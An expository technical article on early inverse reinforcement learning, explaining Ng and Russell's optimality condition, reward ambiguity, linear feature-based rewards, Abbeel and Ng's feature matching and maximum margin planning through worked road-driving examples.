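# Linear rewards and optimal experts in early inverse reinforcement learning, and how later methods relaxed both assumptions

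## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the algorithm is given the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The person or system being observed is called the demonstrator. Much of the literature uses "expert" instead, but the term does not imply that the demonstrator does the task well.

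Stuart Russell usually gets the credit for posing the problem, in a three-page abstract from 1998, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published a mathematical treatment with three algorithms. Their methods and those of the next few years mostly relied on two simplifying assumptions, that the reward is linear and that the demonstrator is optimal. Much of the later research tries to do without them. A very small example is the easiest way to see what these assumptions mean and why researchers needed them.

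### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

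In a simple example, a town has two roads, a side street (state 1) and a main road (state 2). At every junction, a driver chooses one of two actions. From either road, action 1 puts the car on the main road and action 2 puts it on the side street. The driver gets a reward of 0 for each stretch on the side street and 1 for each stretch on the main road, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, such as "always take the main road". The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from that state onwards. Under "always take the main road", a driver who starts on the main road has value $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A driver who starts on the side street gets no reward for the first stretch and then joins the main road, so the value is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Under "always take the side street", the two values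 are 1 and 0. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's from every state, and here it is to always take the main road.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the same description to a real city, modelling the roads around Pittsburgh as a Markov decision process. The process has over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, which are the possible moves at intersections. The destination of a trip is a state at which the driver stops receiving negative rewards.

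### The inverse problem, and why a reward is worth having

The inverse problem is to find a reward function for which the driver's policy is optimal. The observer doesn't know the reward, but knows the roads, the actions, where each action leads and the discount factor, and has watched the driver long enough to know the policy. In the more realistic version, the observer has only a finite set of recorded trips.

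Behaviour cloning skips the reward and copies the policy by fitting a model that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain the drawback with a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from example routes. If the robot has only copied the turns, it has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the demonstrator never visited, but if it has inferred that the demonstrator likes high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a new route. They add that the demonstrator's best policy may not be the best one for a learner with a different body or different capabilities. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

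A reward can also be hard to write by hand. Most people can drive, but few could state how many seconds of delay a slightly safer lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example where the designer may struggle to specify such trade-offs. Sometimes the reward is itself the object of study. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, list finding out what reward a natural system is optimising as one use of IRL.

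The argument from transfer depends on recovering the right reward, or at least one that leads to the right behaviour in new situations. There are mathematical reasons to doubt that observed behaviour alone is enough to identify such a reward.

### When is a known policy optimal?

For a finite set of states, Ng and Russell found the exact condition that a reward must meet. Call the demonstrator's action $a_1$ in every state (if the demonstrator does different things in different states, one can relabel the actions state by state). The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

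$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ are transition matrices, where each state's row gives the probabilities of landing in each state after taking action $a_1$ or $a$ there. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\succeq$ means that every entry of the result must be at least zero.

The right-hand part of the product, $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, is the list of state values under the demonstrator's policy. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, or $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, and solving for $V$ gives this expression. The lecture notes in IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the undiscounted version the same way. The inverse also equals the sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, whose entries count the discounted visits to each state from each starting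 point, so multiplying these visits by the states' rewards and adding the results gives the value of each starting point.

The factor on the left, $P_{a_1} - P_a$, is the difference between the two actions' transition probabilities. The whole product is the expected value of the next state if the demonstrator acts as usual, minus the expected value if it tries action $a$ once and then returns to its usual policy. The condition requires that no such one-off deviation increases expected value. By the Bellman optimality condition, a standard result on Markov decision processes, longer deviations can't increase it either. The proof in Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* begins with that result. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

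In the two-road town, suppose that the driver always takes action 1. Both rows of $P_{a_1}$ are then $(0, 1)$, since action 1 leads to the main road from anywhere, and both rows of $P_{a_2}$ are $(1, 0)$. The values come out as

$$V_1 = R_1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} R_2, \qquad V_2 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} R_2.$$

Each row of $P_{a_1} - P_{a_2}$ is $(-1, 1)$, so the condition demands $V_2 - V_1 \geq 0$ for both states. Subtracting, the terms in $\gamma$ cancel and what remains is

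$$R_2 \geq R_1.$$

It is sensible to infer that the driver likes the main road at least as much as the side street, but a record of this driver's choices, however long, cannot establish anything more.

### Reward ambiguity

Every pair $(R_1, R_2)$ with $R_2 \geq R_1$ is consistent with the observed behaviour, including (0, 1), (0, 1000), (−7, −6) and (0, 0). The all-zero reward is a solution to every IRL problem of this kind because it makes every policy optimal. The set of all rewards consistent with the behaviour, under the observer's assumptions, is called the feasible reward set. In this example, it is half of the plane.

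*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three sources of the ambiguity. Constant rewards make all behaviour optimal, arithmetic operations such as rescaling leave behaviour unchanged, and the observed behaviour may be consistent with two substantively different rewards. The paper treats the ambiguity from rescaling as rather superficial, which seems right for most purposes, since a driver with rewards (0, 1000) ranks every policy exactly as one with rewards (0, 1) does.

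Potential-based shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing the optimal policies. It assigns each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. When the discounted rewards along a route are summed, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

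The reshaped reward can look like a different motive. Start from the rewards (0, 1) with $\gamma = 0.9$, and give the side street potential 0 and the main road potential 10. Turning onto the main road now gives a reward of 9, leaving it gives −9, and staying on either road gives 0. The original driver enjoys being on the main road, while the reshaped driver enjoys only joining it. Both drivers still take the main road and stay there, because leaving it to rejoin would bring the reshaped driver −9 at once and then only 8.1 after discounting.

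Shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transitions are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues and extends it to describe all transformations with this property. This ambiguity remains even when the demonstrator picks actions at random, in proportions that reveal how much better one action is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n \times k$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n \times (k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ remain free, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, showing that for a fixed starting distribution and fixed transitions, such behaviour identifies the reward only up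 to shaping and up to changes in places the demonstrator never goes.

For a strictly optimal demonstrator in a single environment, the feasible set is larger still, and some of the extra rewards can lead to harmful behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the driver can also reach the town by a third road, which passes a school, but still always takes the main road. The condition now requires the main road's reward to be at least as high as each of the other two, but doesn't determine how those two compare. Rewards of 0 for the side street, 1 for the main road and 0.9 for the school road fit the behaviour perfectly, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and −100. One reason to infer a reward instead of copying the policy is to handle changes such as a road closure. But if the main road closes, the first reward sends the car past the school and the second sends it down the side street.

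*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, as in the example, all but the most trivial environments have rewards that share the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. The proof is a counting argument. A finite environment has finitely many possible patterns of optimal actions, but rewards can order its policies in uncountably many ways, so more than one ordering must share the same pattern.

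Ng and Russell added a tie-breaker. Among the rewards that pass the test, their method prefers one that makes the demonstrator's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible. It also caps the size of the rewards and applies an adjustable penalty that favours small ones. The test is a set of linear inequalities in $R$, so a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can find the answer. In the three-road town with rewards capped at 1 in size and no penalty, the method gives the main road 1 and both other roads −1. A moderate penalty raises the other roads to 0, and a heavy enough one brings back the all-zero reward. None of these answers separates the side street from the school road, because the data give no basis for doing so. The tie-breaker produces a usable reward, but it adds the researcher's preference for a certain kind of answer, not information about the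 driver. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* describes the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions, rather than adding assumptions until one reward is left.

### Older roots, and the two assumptions

Control engineers had run into the same difficulty decades earlier. Kalaba and Bellman studied one version of it in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (1963). In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which performance measures make a given control law optimal, and answered the question for linear systems with quadratic costs. Obermayer and Muckler applied Kalman's theory to models of human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (1965). Their results were inconclusive, and they warned that even an unstable system can count as optimal if any loss function is allowed.

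Kalman kept the problem manageable by fixing the form of the cost in advance and assuming the controller was optimal. Early IRL methods relied on two corresponding assumptions. The linear-reward assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state, such as speed or road type, that the researcher chooses beforehand. The optimality assumption is that the demonstrator's behaviour earns as much of that reward as any behaviour could.

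The linearity assumption concerns the form of the reward, while the optimality assumption concerns how behaviour follows from it. Ng and Russell's condition requires only optimality. Each state can have its own reward value, without any features. Their paper introduces linear rewards for problems where there may be infinitely many states, so a table of values cannot be used. Either assumption can also fail while the other holds. A driver who enjoys the main road only when it is both dry and light may drive optimally, yet no weighted sum of "dry" and "light" reproduces that preference. Another driver may simply prefer the main road but miss the turning one day in ten. An observer who assumes that this second driver is optimal has to conclude that both actions are equally good to the driver, and hence that $R_1 = R_2$.

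## Linear rewards and the algorithms built on them

In symbols, a linear reward has the form

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

With the features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ fixed, the algorithm only has to find the weights $w$. The reward is linear in the features, which can themselves be any functions of the state.

Suppose a driver can choose among roads with speed limits of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, and always takes the 50 road. If the only feature is the speed limit $v$, no weight explains this behaviour well. A positive weight makes the 70 road best, a negative one makes the 30 road best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal. With $v^2$ as a second feature, the reward $100v - v^2$ is 2,100, 2,500 and 2,100 for the three roads, so the 50 road is best. This reward is linear in the two features even though it is quadratic in the speed limit.

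With one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, every reward on a finite set of states is linear. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about state-action pairs, and argue that the assumption is fairly unrestrictive if the features are rich enough. They are right, but such a reward needs a separate weight for every state or state-action pair, as a table would. The assumption saves work only when there are few features, and then much depends on choosing the right ones. They have to cover everything the demonstrator cares about and distinguish between those things. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists sensitivity to the choice of features among the main challenges of the field.

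### Ng and Russell's linear program

Where a table of rewards won't do, as with a car whose position and speed vary continuously, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses a linear reward, which keeps the problem easy to solve. A policy's value is a sum of expected rewards, so if the reward is a weighted sum, the value is too:

$$V^\pi = w_1 V_1^\pi + \dots + w_k V_k^\pi.$$

Here $V_i^\pi$ is the value the policy would have if feature $\phi_i$ were the whole reward. One can compute or estimate these $k$ functions before knowing any weights. $D_{s,a}(w)$ is the expected next value after the demonstrator's action $a_1$ minus the expected next value after another action $a$, both taken in state $s$. The optimality condition from the table version becomes $D_{s,a}(w) \geq 0$, which is linear in $w$.

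Two difficulties remain. An infinite set of states gives infinitely many conditions, so Ng and Russell check only a large finite sample $S_0$. There may also be no weights, apart from all zeros, that satisfy every condition, as with the driver on the 50 road when speed is the only feature. They therefore allow violations at a price. As Arthur Fischer sets out in a 2012 review of the method, the program is to maximise

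$$\sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \neq a_1} p\big(D_{s,a}(w)\big) \quad \text{with every } |w_i| \leq 1,$$

where $p(x) = x$ if $x$ is at least zero and $p(x) = 2x$ otherwise. A violation thus costs twice what an equally large success earns. The factor of 2 is a rule of thumb.

The problem can be written as a linear program despite the minimum and the kink in $p$, because $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$. One can add a variable $z_s$ for each sampled state and maximise the sum of the $z_s$, requiring $z_s \leq D_{s,a}(w)$ and $z_s \leq 2D_{s,a}(w)$ for every alternative action $a$. The objective and constraints are then linear in $w$ and $z$, and an ordinary linear-programming solver can handle thousands of such constraints. If the reward were not linear in its parameters, this would no longer be a linear program.

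The penalty helps when some reward fits the demonstrator's choices in most places and fails in a few, but it does not make up for a missing feature. If speed is the only feature, any non-zero weight violates the condition at every junction where the driver can choose among the three roads, so the program returns a weight of zero.

Their last algorithm doesn't require the observer to know the whole policy. It estimates the value of each feature from recorded trajectories and looks for weights under which the demonstrator does better than the other policies on a list. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this algorithm "not very practical/efficient but still important first step". Abbeel and Ng kept the loop and added a stopping rule and a proof that the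 loop ends.

### Feature expectations

Their analysis depends on separating what an agent wants from what it does. Take any policy $\pi$ and write out its expected discounted reward:

$$E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The weights come out of the sum because they are the same at every step. The remaining term, $\mu(\pi)$, is a list of $k$ numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the expected discounted total of one feature. $\mu(\pi)$ depends on the policy and the environment, but not on the weights.

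Take a trip of three stretches with $\gamma = 0.5$, and two features, one equal to 1 on fast roads and the other equal to 1 on quiet roads. Route A takes a fast road, another fast road and then a quiet one, so its features are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The fast-road total is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and the quiet-road total is 0.25, which gives $\mu_A = (1.5, 0.25)$. Route B is the mirror image, quiet, quiet and fast, with $\mu_B = (0.25, 1.5)$. For a driver with weights $w = (0.6, 0.4)$, the values are

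$$w \cdot \mu_A = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, \qquad w \cdot \mu_B = 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75.$$

This driver should take route A. Swapping the weights swaps the values. An observer who sees the driver choose A over B and assumes the choice is optimal learns only that $w_1 \geq w_2$.

Under a linear reward, $\mu$ contains everything about a policy that affects its value. Two policies may take different roads, but if their feature expectations are equal, they have the same value under every reward that is a weighted sum of those features. The learner may not need to see the actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies learners that receive only feature vectors, and gives the example of learning to drive from a video that shows the car's movements but not what the driver does.

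### Matching instead of identifying

Abbeel and Ng saw that this makes it possible to imitate a demonstrator without working out its reward. They assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights $w^*$ add up to at most 1. They also assume a solver that finds the best policy for any given reward. The demonstrator is trying to maximise the true reward, though it need not succeed. If $\mu_E$ is the demonstrator's vector of feature expectations, and the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ with $\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \leq \epsilon$, then for any allowed weights

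$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\leq\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\leq\; \epsilon.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a vector has length at most 1 if the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes route A, while the learner takes A on 92% of trips and B on the rest. The learner's feature expectations are (1.4, 0.35), about 0.14 from the demonstrator's. By the inequality, the gap is at most 0.14 for every driver. The actual gap is 0.02 for the driver with weights (0.6, 0.4) and 0.1 for one who cares only about fast roads.

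To find such a policy, the max-margin version of the algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t \leq \epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$.
5. Compute its feature expectations, add them to the list and return to step 2.

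Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. Limiting the length of $w$ makes it a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem when it separates one point labelled "demonstrator" from a set of points labelled "other". Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the "reward function" as a classifier that can distinguish the demonstrator from every policy found so far. Step 4 searches for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the demonstrator.

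When the loop stops, the user has a list of policies. For any allowed weights, at least one policy on the list does no more than $\epsilon$ worse than the demonstrator, but which one depends on the weights. The user can inspect the policies and choose one, and a theorem about convex sets shows that at most $k+1$ need to be inspected. Alternatively, the user can mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each trip and following it throughout. Abbeel and Ng choose the probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations as close as possible to the demonstrator's. For instance, a demonstrator who alternates between routes A and B has feature expectations of (0.875, 0.875), and an even mixture of the two routes reproduces them exactly.

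A mixture that chooses between policies by a coin toss before the trip is awkward to describe. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* how to turn any such mixture into a single policy that depends only on the current state. They used the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. In each state, the new policy picks actions in proportion to the mixture's occupancy measure, which keeps the feature expectations the same.

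The projection version does not need the quadratic program. It keeps a point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu_0$, and uses the difference $\mu_E - \bar\mu$ as the weights. It finds the best policy for these weights, then moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ to that policy's feature expectations. If the demonstrator takes route A and the algorithm starts from B, the first weights are $(1.5, 0.25) - (0.25, 1.5) = (1.25, -1.25)$. The best route under these weights is A, so the distance to the demonstrator falls to zero and the algorithm stops after one round.

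Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, later recognised this procedure as the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956. The feature expectations of all policies, including mixtures, form a polytope (a solid with flat faces), and the task is to find its closest point to $\mu_E$. The polytope can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, which is far too many to list, but at each step the method needs only the corner furthest in a given direction. Finding this corner is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

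### Bounds on iterations and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to $\mu_E$ by at least a fixed factor as long as the distance exceeds $\epsilon$.

In practice, the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recorded trajectories. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

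$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

of them. Neither formula contains the number of states. A reward with ten features calls for the same number of demonstrations in a village as in a large city, although the solver in step 4 has much more work to do in the city. This independence is probably the largest practical benefit of the linear assumption, and one-feature-per-state rewards forfeit it, because $k$ then equals the number of states.

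This formula gives pessimistic estimates. With 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 95% chance of success, the estimate is about 100,000 trajectories to get within 10 units of the demonstrator's total, when the largest possible total is 100.

Zahavy and colleagues later removed the logarithmic factor from the iteration count by applying the standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe. They also report that a 2008 method by Syed and Schapire, which treats the choice of weights and the choice of policy as a two-player game, replaces the factor $k$ with $\log k$. Zahavy and colleagues' own variant takes "away steps", which remove weight from policies that no longer help the mixture, and its iteration count grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. But its speed depends on the shape of the polytope, and they leave open how to bound this dependence in terms of the environment.

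Abbeel and Ng's theorem also assumes that the solver in step 4 is exact. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) gives a bound for an approximate solver with error $\epsilon_{RL}$, where $\epsilon^2 - \epsilon_{RL}$ replaces $\epsilon^2$ in the denominator. The solver's error must therefore be smaller than the square of the target $\epsilon$, so a target of 0.1 requires a solver error below 0.01.

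### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. The agent chose one of the four compass directions at each step, but 30% of the time it moved at random instead. They divided each grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave each region one feature, equal to 1 inside it and 0 outside. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, so a grid had about six rewarding regions on average. Such a reward is exactly linear in the 64 features, although no weighted sum of the agent's row and column numbers could describe it.

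They compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the demonstrator directly. The first repeated the demonstrator's action in any state where it had seen one, and otherwise acted at random. The other two applied one rule throughout each region. One took the demonstrator's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random in the observed proportions. The algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the alternatives needed. The region-by-region rules did better than state-by-state copying when data were scarce, but never reached the demonstrator's level, because a good route may need different moves in different parts of one region. Specifying in advance which regions had rewards further reduced the number of demonstrations the algorithm needed. The max-margin and projection versions converged at similar speeds, with projection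 slightly ahead.

This is good evidence that a compact reward can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. However, the setting met both assumptions perfectly, since the true reward was a weighted sum of the given features and the demonstrator was optimal. The plain copying method was also a weak baseline because it could not generalise from one cell to the next.

### What the guarantee covers

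The theorem guarantees a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own, unknown reward. Despite the ambiguity of rewards, there is no need to find the true weights, because a policy that matches $\mu_E$ performs about as well as the demonstrator under every allowed set of weights.

The guarantee does not cover the weights that the algorithm produces along the way. In the two-route example, the true weights were (0.6, 0.4), but the projection version stopped with (1.25, −1.25), which penalises quiet roads even though the driver likes them. This makes no difference to the original choice between A and B. But if the driver later has to choose between a quiet road and one that is neither fast nor quiet, the quiet road scores higher under the true reward (0.4 to 0) and lower under the learned reward (−1.25 to 0). The main argument for inferring a reward was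 that it would carry over to new situations, and the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and their second experiment hints at this. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced each style recognisably. The learned weights mostly made sense, penalising collisions in the careful style and rewarding them in the aggressive one. But the careful driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, and the learned weights for the two were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

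The inequality also means that a policy matching the demonstrator to within $\epsilon$ can do at most $\epsilon$ better, so a policy that closely copies a poor driver will also drive poorly.

### Rewards that are only nearly linear

All of this assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the true reward also includes a residual $r(s)$, so that $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s) + r(s)$, Abbeel and Ng state that performance degrades gracefully, with the learner doing worse than the demonstrator by at most an additional $O(\|r\|_\infty)$, where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the residual in any state.

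The $O$ hides a constant that matters a good deal. Over a whole trip, the residual can add or subtract at most $\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ from a policy's total. In the worst case, it helps the demonstrator and hurts the learner by this much, so the full bound on the shortfall is

$$\epsilon + \frac{2\|r\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 100. A residual of at most 0.001 then reduces the return by at most 0.2, which is negligible, while a residual of 0.05 can reduce it by 10. At 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 100, which is uninformative because no two policies can differ by more than that. Ignoring the state and guessing a reward of 0.5 everywhere also gives a residual of 0.5. The bound is therefore informative when the features capture almost all of the reward in every state, and uninformative when they do no better than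 a constant. Some simple preferences fall in between, such as that of the driver who enjoys the main road only when it is both dry and light. The closest weighted sum of "dry", "light" and a constant is still off by 0.25.

Since the bound uses the largest residual, a single state can make it uninformative. Suppose the features record speed and lane but not schools, and the demonstrator strongly dislikes driving past one. The residual is large at the school and zero everywhere else. A learner can match the demonstrator's speed and lane and still drive past the school every day, because the difference does not affect $\mu$. The bound correctly gives no useful guarantee here, but the user can't tell, because calculating the residual requires knowing the true reward. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) describes linear rewards as a common setting in imitation learning,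 so the choice of features is still a problem.

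## The assumption that the demonstrator is optimal

Even with the right features, an observer needs a rule that links the demonstrator's choices to its reward. According to Arora and Doshi, the usual rule is that the observed agent follows an optimal policy. The early methods rely on this to different degrees. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from "observed, optimal behavior", and their condition requires every action the demonstrator takes to be optimal. Maximum margin planning (2006) requires each demonstration to score better than all alternatives by a margin, but allows violations with a penalty. Abbeel and Ng impose neither condition. Their expert tries to maximise a linear reward "without necessarily succeeding", and they use its performance only as the level the learner has to match.

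Later accounts sometimes miss this difference. Abbeel and Ng suggest that it may help to think of the demonstrator's policy as optimal, but add that they don't require it. Yet Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lists trajectories "sampled from optimal policy" among Abbeel and Ng's assumptions. Ng and Russell knew that their own condition was demanding and, according to The Gradient, named suboptimal actions as an important problem for further research.

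### One slip in ten choices

Suppose a driver comes to the same junction ten times, and takes road A nine times and road B once. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the expected total reward after each choice. If every choice was optimal, the nine trips on A imply $Q_A \geq Q_B$, and the one trip on B implies $Q_B \geq Q_A$. Both can hold only if

$$Q_A = Q_B.$$

If a driver takes road A nine times and another road once, an observer who assumes the driver is optimal has to conclude that the driver doesn't care which road to take. The observer would have to conclude the same if the driver had taken A 999 times and the other road once. Most people would say that the driver prefers A and made one mistake, and later methods that treat mistakes as random noise also infer this.

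With a linear reward, a mistake at one junction affects what the observer infers about the whole city. If A and B differ only in that A is a fast road, the equality forces the weight on fast roads to zero. The observer must then conclude that speed doesn't matter to this driver anywhere, even at junctions where the driver took the fast road every time. With $k$ features, $k$ such mistakes can leave only the all-zero reward, if the options at the $k$ junctions differ in independent ways.

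Ng and Russell's version for large state spaces avoids this by allowing violations but penalizing them at double weight. Let $d = Q_A - Q_B$ be A's advantage. If the same rule scores each of the ten choices, a positive $d$ adds $9d$ for the nine choices of A and subtracts $2d$ for the one choice of B. The total is $7d$, so the program makes $d$ as large as the cap on the weights allows. With three slips in ten, the total is still positive, at $7d - 6d = d$, and the answer is the same as with no slips. With four slips, the best answer is $d = 0$. The penalty keeps a few mistakes from changing the conclusion, but the result doesn't show how consistent the driver was.

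### Maximum margin planning

An outdoor robot's perception software describes each patch of ground by features such as slope and vegetation, and its route planner needs a cost for each patch. Engineers usually hand-tune the rule that turns features into costs until the robot behaves well. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned the rule from example paths to spare engineers this tedious work.

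For demonstration $i$, let $f_i$ be the path's feature totals and $f(y)$ those of some other path $y$ on the same map. A loss $L_i(y)$ measures how far $y$ departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the cells that $y$ visits and the demonstrator did not. Leaving out a factor that adjusts for the length of each path, the method solves

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i^{\,q} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f_i + \zeta_i \ \geq\ w \cdot f(y) + L_i(y) \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } y.$$

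Without the $\zeta_i$, the constraint would require the demonstrated path to have a higher reward than every alternative, by a margin equal to the loss. The margin is small for a path that differs in two cells and large for one that crosses the map elsewhere. The all-zero reward fails this requirement because it gives every path the same reward. Large weights would magnify any difference in reward, so the first term keeps them small.

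Each slack variable $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which demonstration $i$ falls short of its required margin, or zero if it doesn't fall short. The constant $C$ scales the penalty for a shortfall, and the power $q$, either 1 or 2, determines whether the penalty is proportional to the shortfall or to its square.

In the ten-choice example, suppose A has a reward of $w$, B has a reward of 0, and the loss is 1 whenever the planner picks the road the driver didn't take. For $w$ between −1 and 1, each trip on A has a slack of $1 - w$, and the trip on B has a slack of $1 + w$. At $w = 0$, all ten slacks are 1. At $w = 1$, nine are zero and one is 2, so the average drops to 0.2. With $q = 1$ and a high enough slack penalty $C$, the method therefore gives $w = 1$, and a planner using this reward always takes A. With $q = 2$ and a very high penalty, it gives $w = 0.8$. If the driver had taken A six times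 and B four times, the method would still give $w = 1$ with $q = 1$, but it would give $w = 0.2$ with $q = 2$, so squared slacks retain some information about how consistent the driver was.

The optimisation needs little more than a fast route planner. In each round, the algorithm adds the loss to the current reward, which makes paths away from the demonstration more attractive, and uses the planner to find the best path. It then moves the weights towards the demonstration's feature totals and away from those of the planner's path. The weights stop changing when the demonstrations outscore the alternatives by the required margins, or when the effects of the remaining shortfalls balance each other and the penalty on large weights.

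In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained their algorithm on a single example path on a satellite image, using a path that followed the road in one run and a path that kept to the trees in another. Each time, the planner reproduced the demonstrated behaviour on a different part of the map. In a second experiment, with laser measurements of the terrain, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the demonstrator's next step. The classifier typically got 70 to 85% of the steps right, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly.

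Ratliff and colleagues claim to assume less than Abbeel and Ng do. They say that feature matching suits an agent that acts near-optimally, while their own method aims only to mimic the output and makes no claim about a real underlying reward. That is a fair description of their aim, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires a linear reward and holds for a bad driver as well as a good one. Ratliff and colleagues' own main guarantee demands more of the demonstrations. It bounds the total loss over $n$ demonstrations by $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so the average loss tends to zero, but it assumes that some weights $w^*$ make every demonstration beat the alternatives by its full margin. No such weights exist for the ten choices, because the trips on A need $w \geq 1$ and the trip on B needs $w \leq -1$. Ratliff and colleagues offer only a weaker result for such cases.

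### When no alternative clearly wins

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue that the margin method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than any alternative. They think this happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something that influenced the demonstrator's choice. Bagnell, one of the paper's co-authors, also helped invent the margin method.

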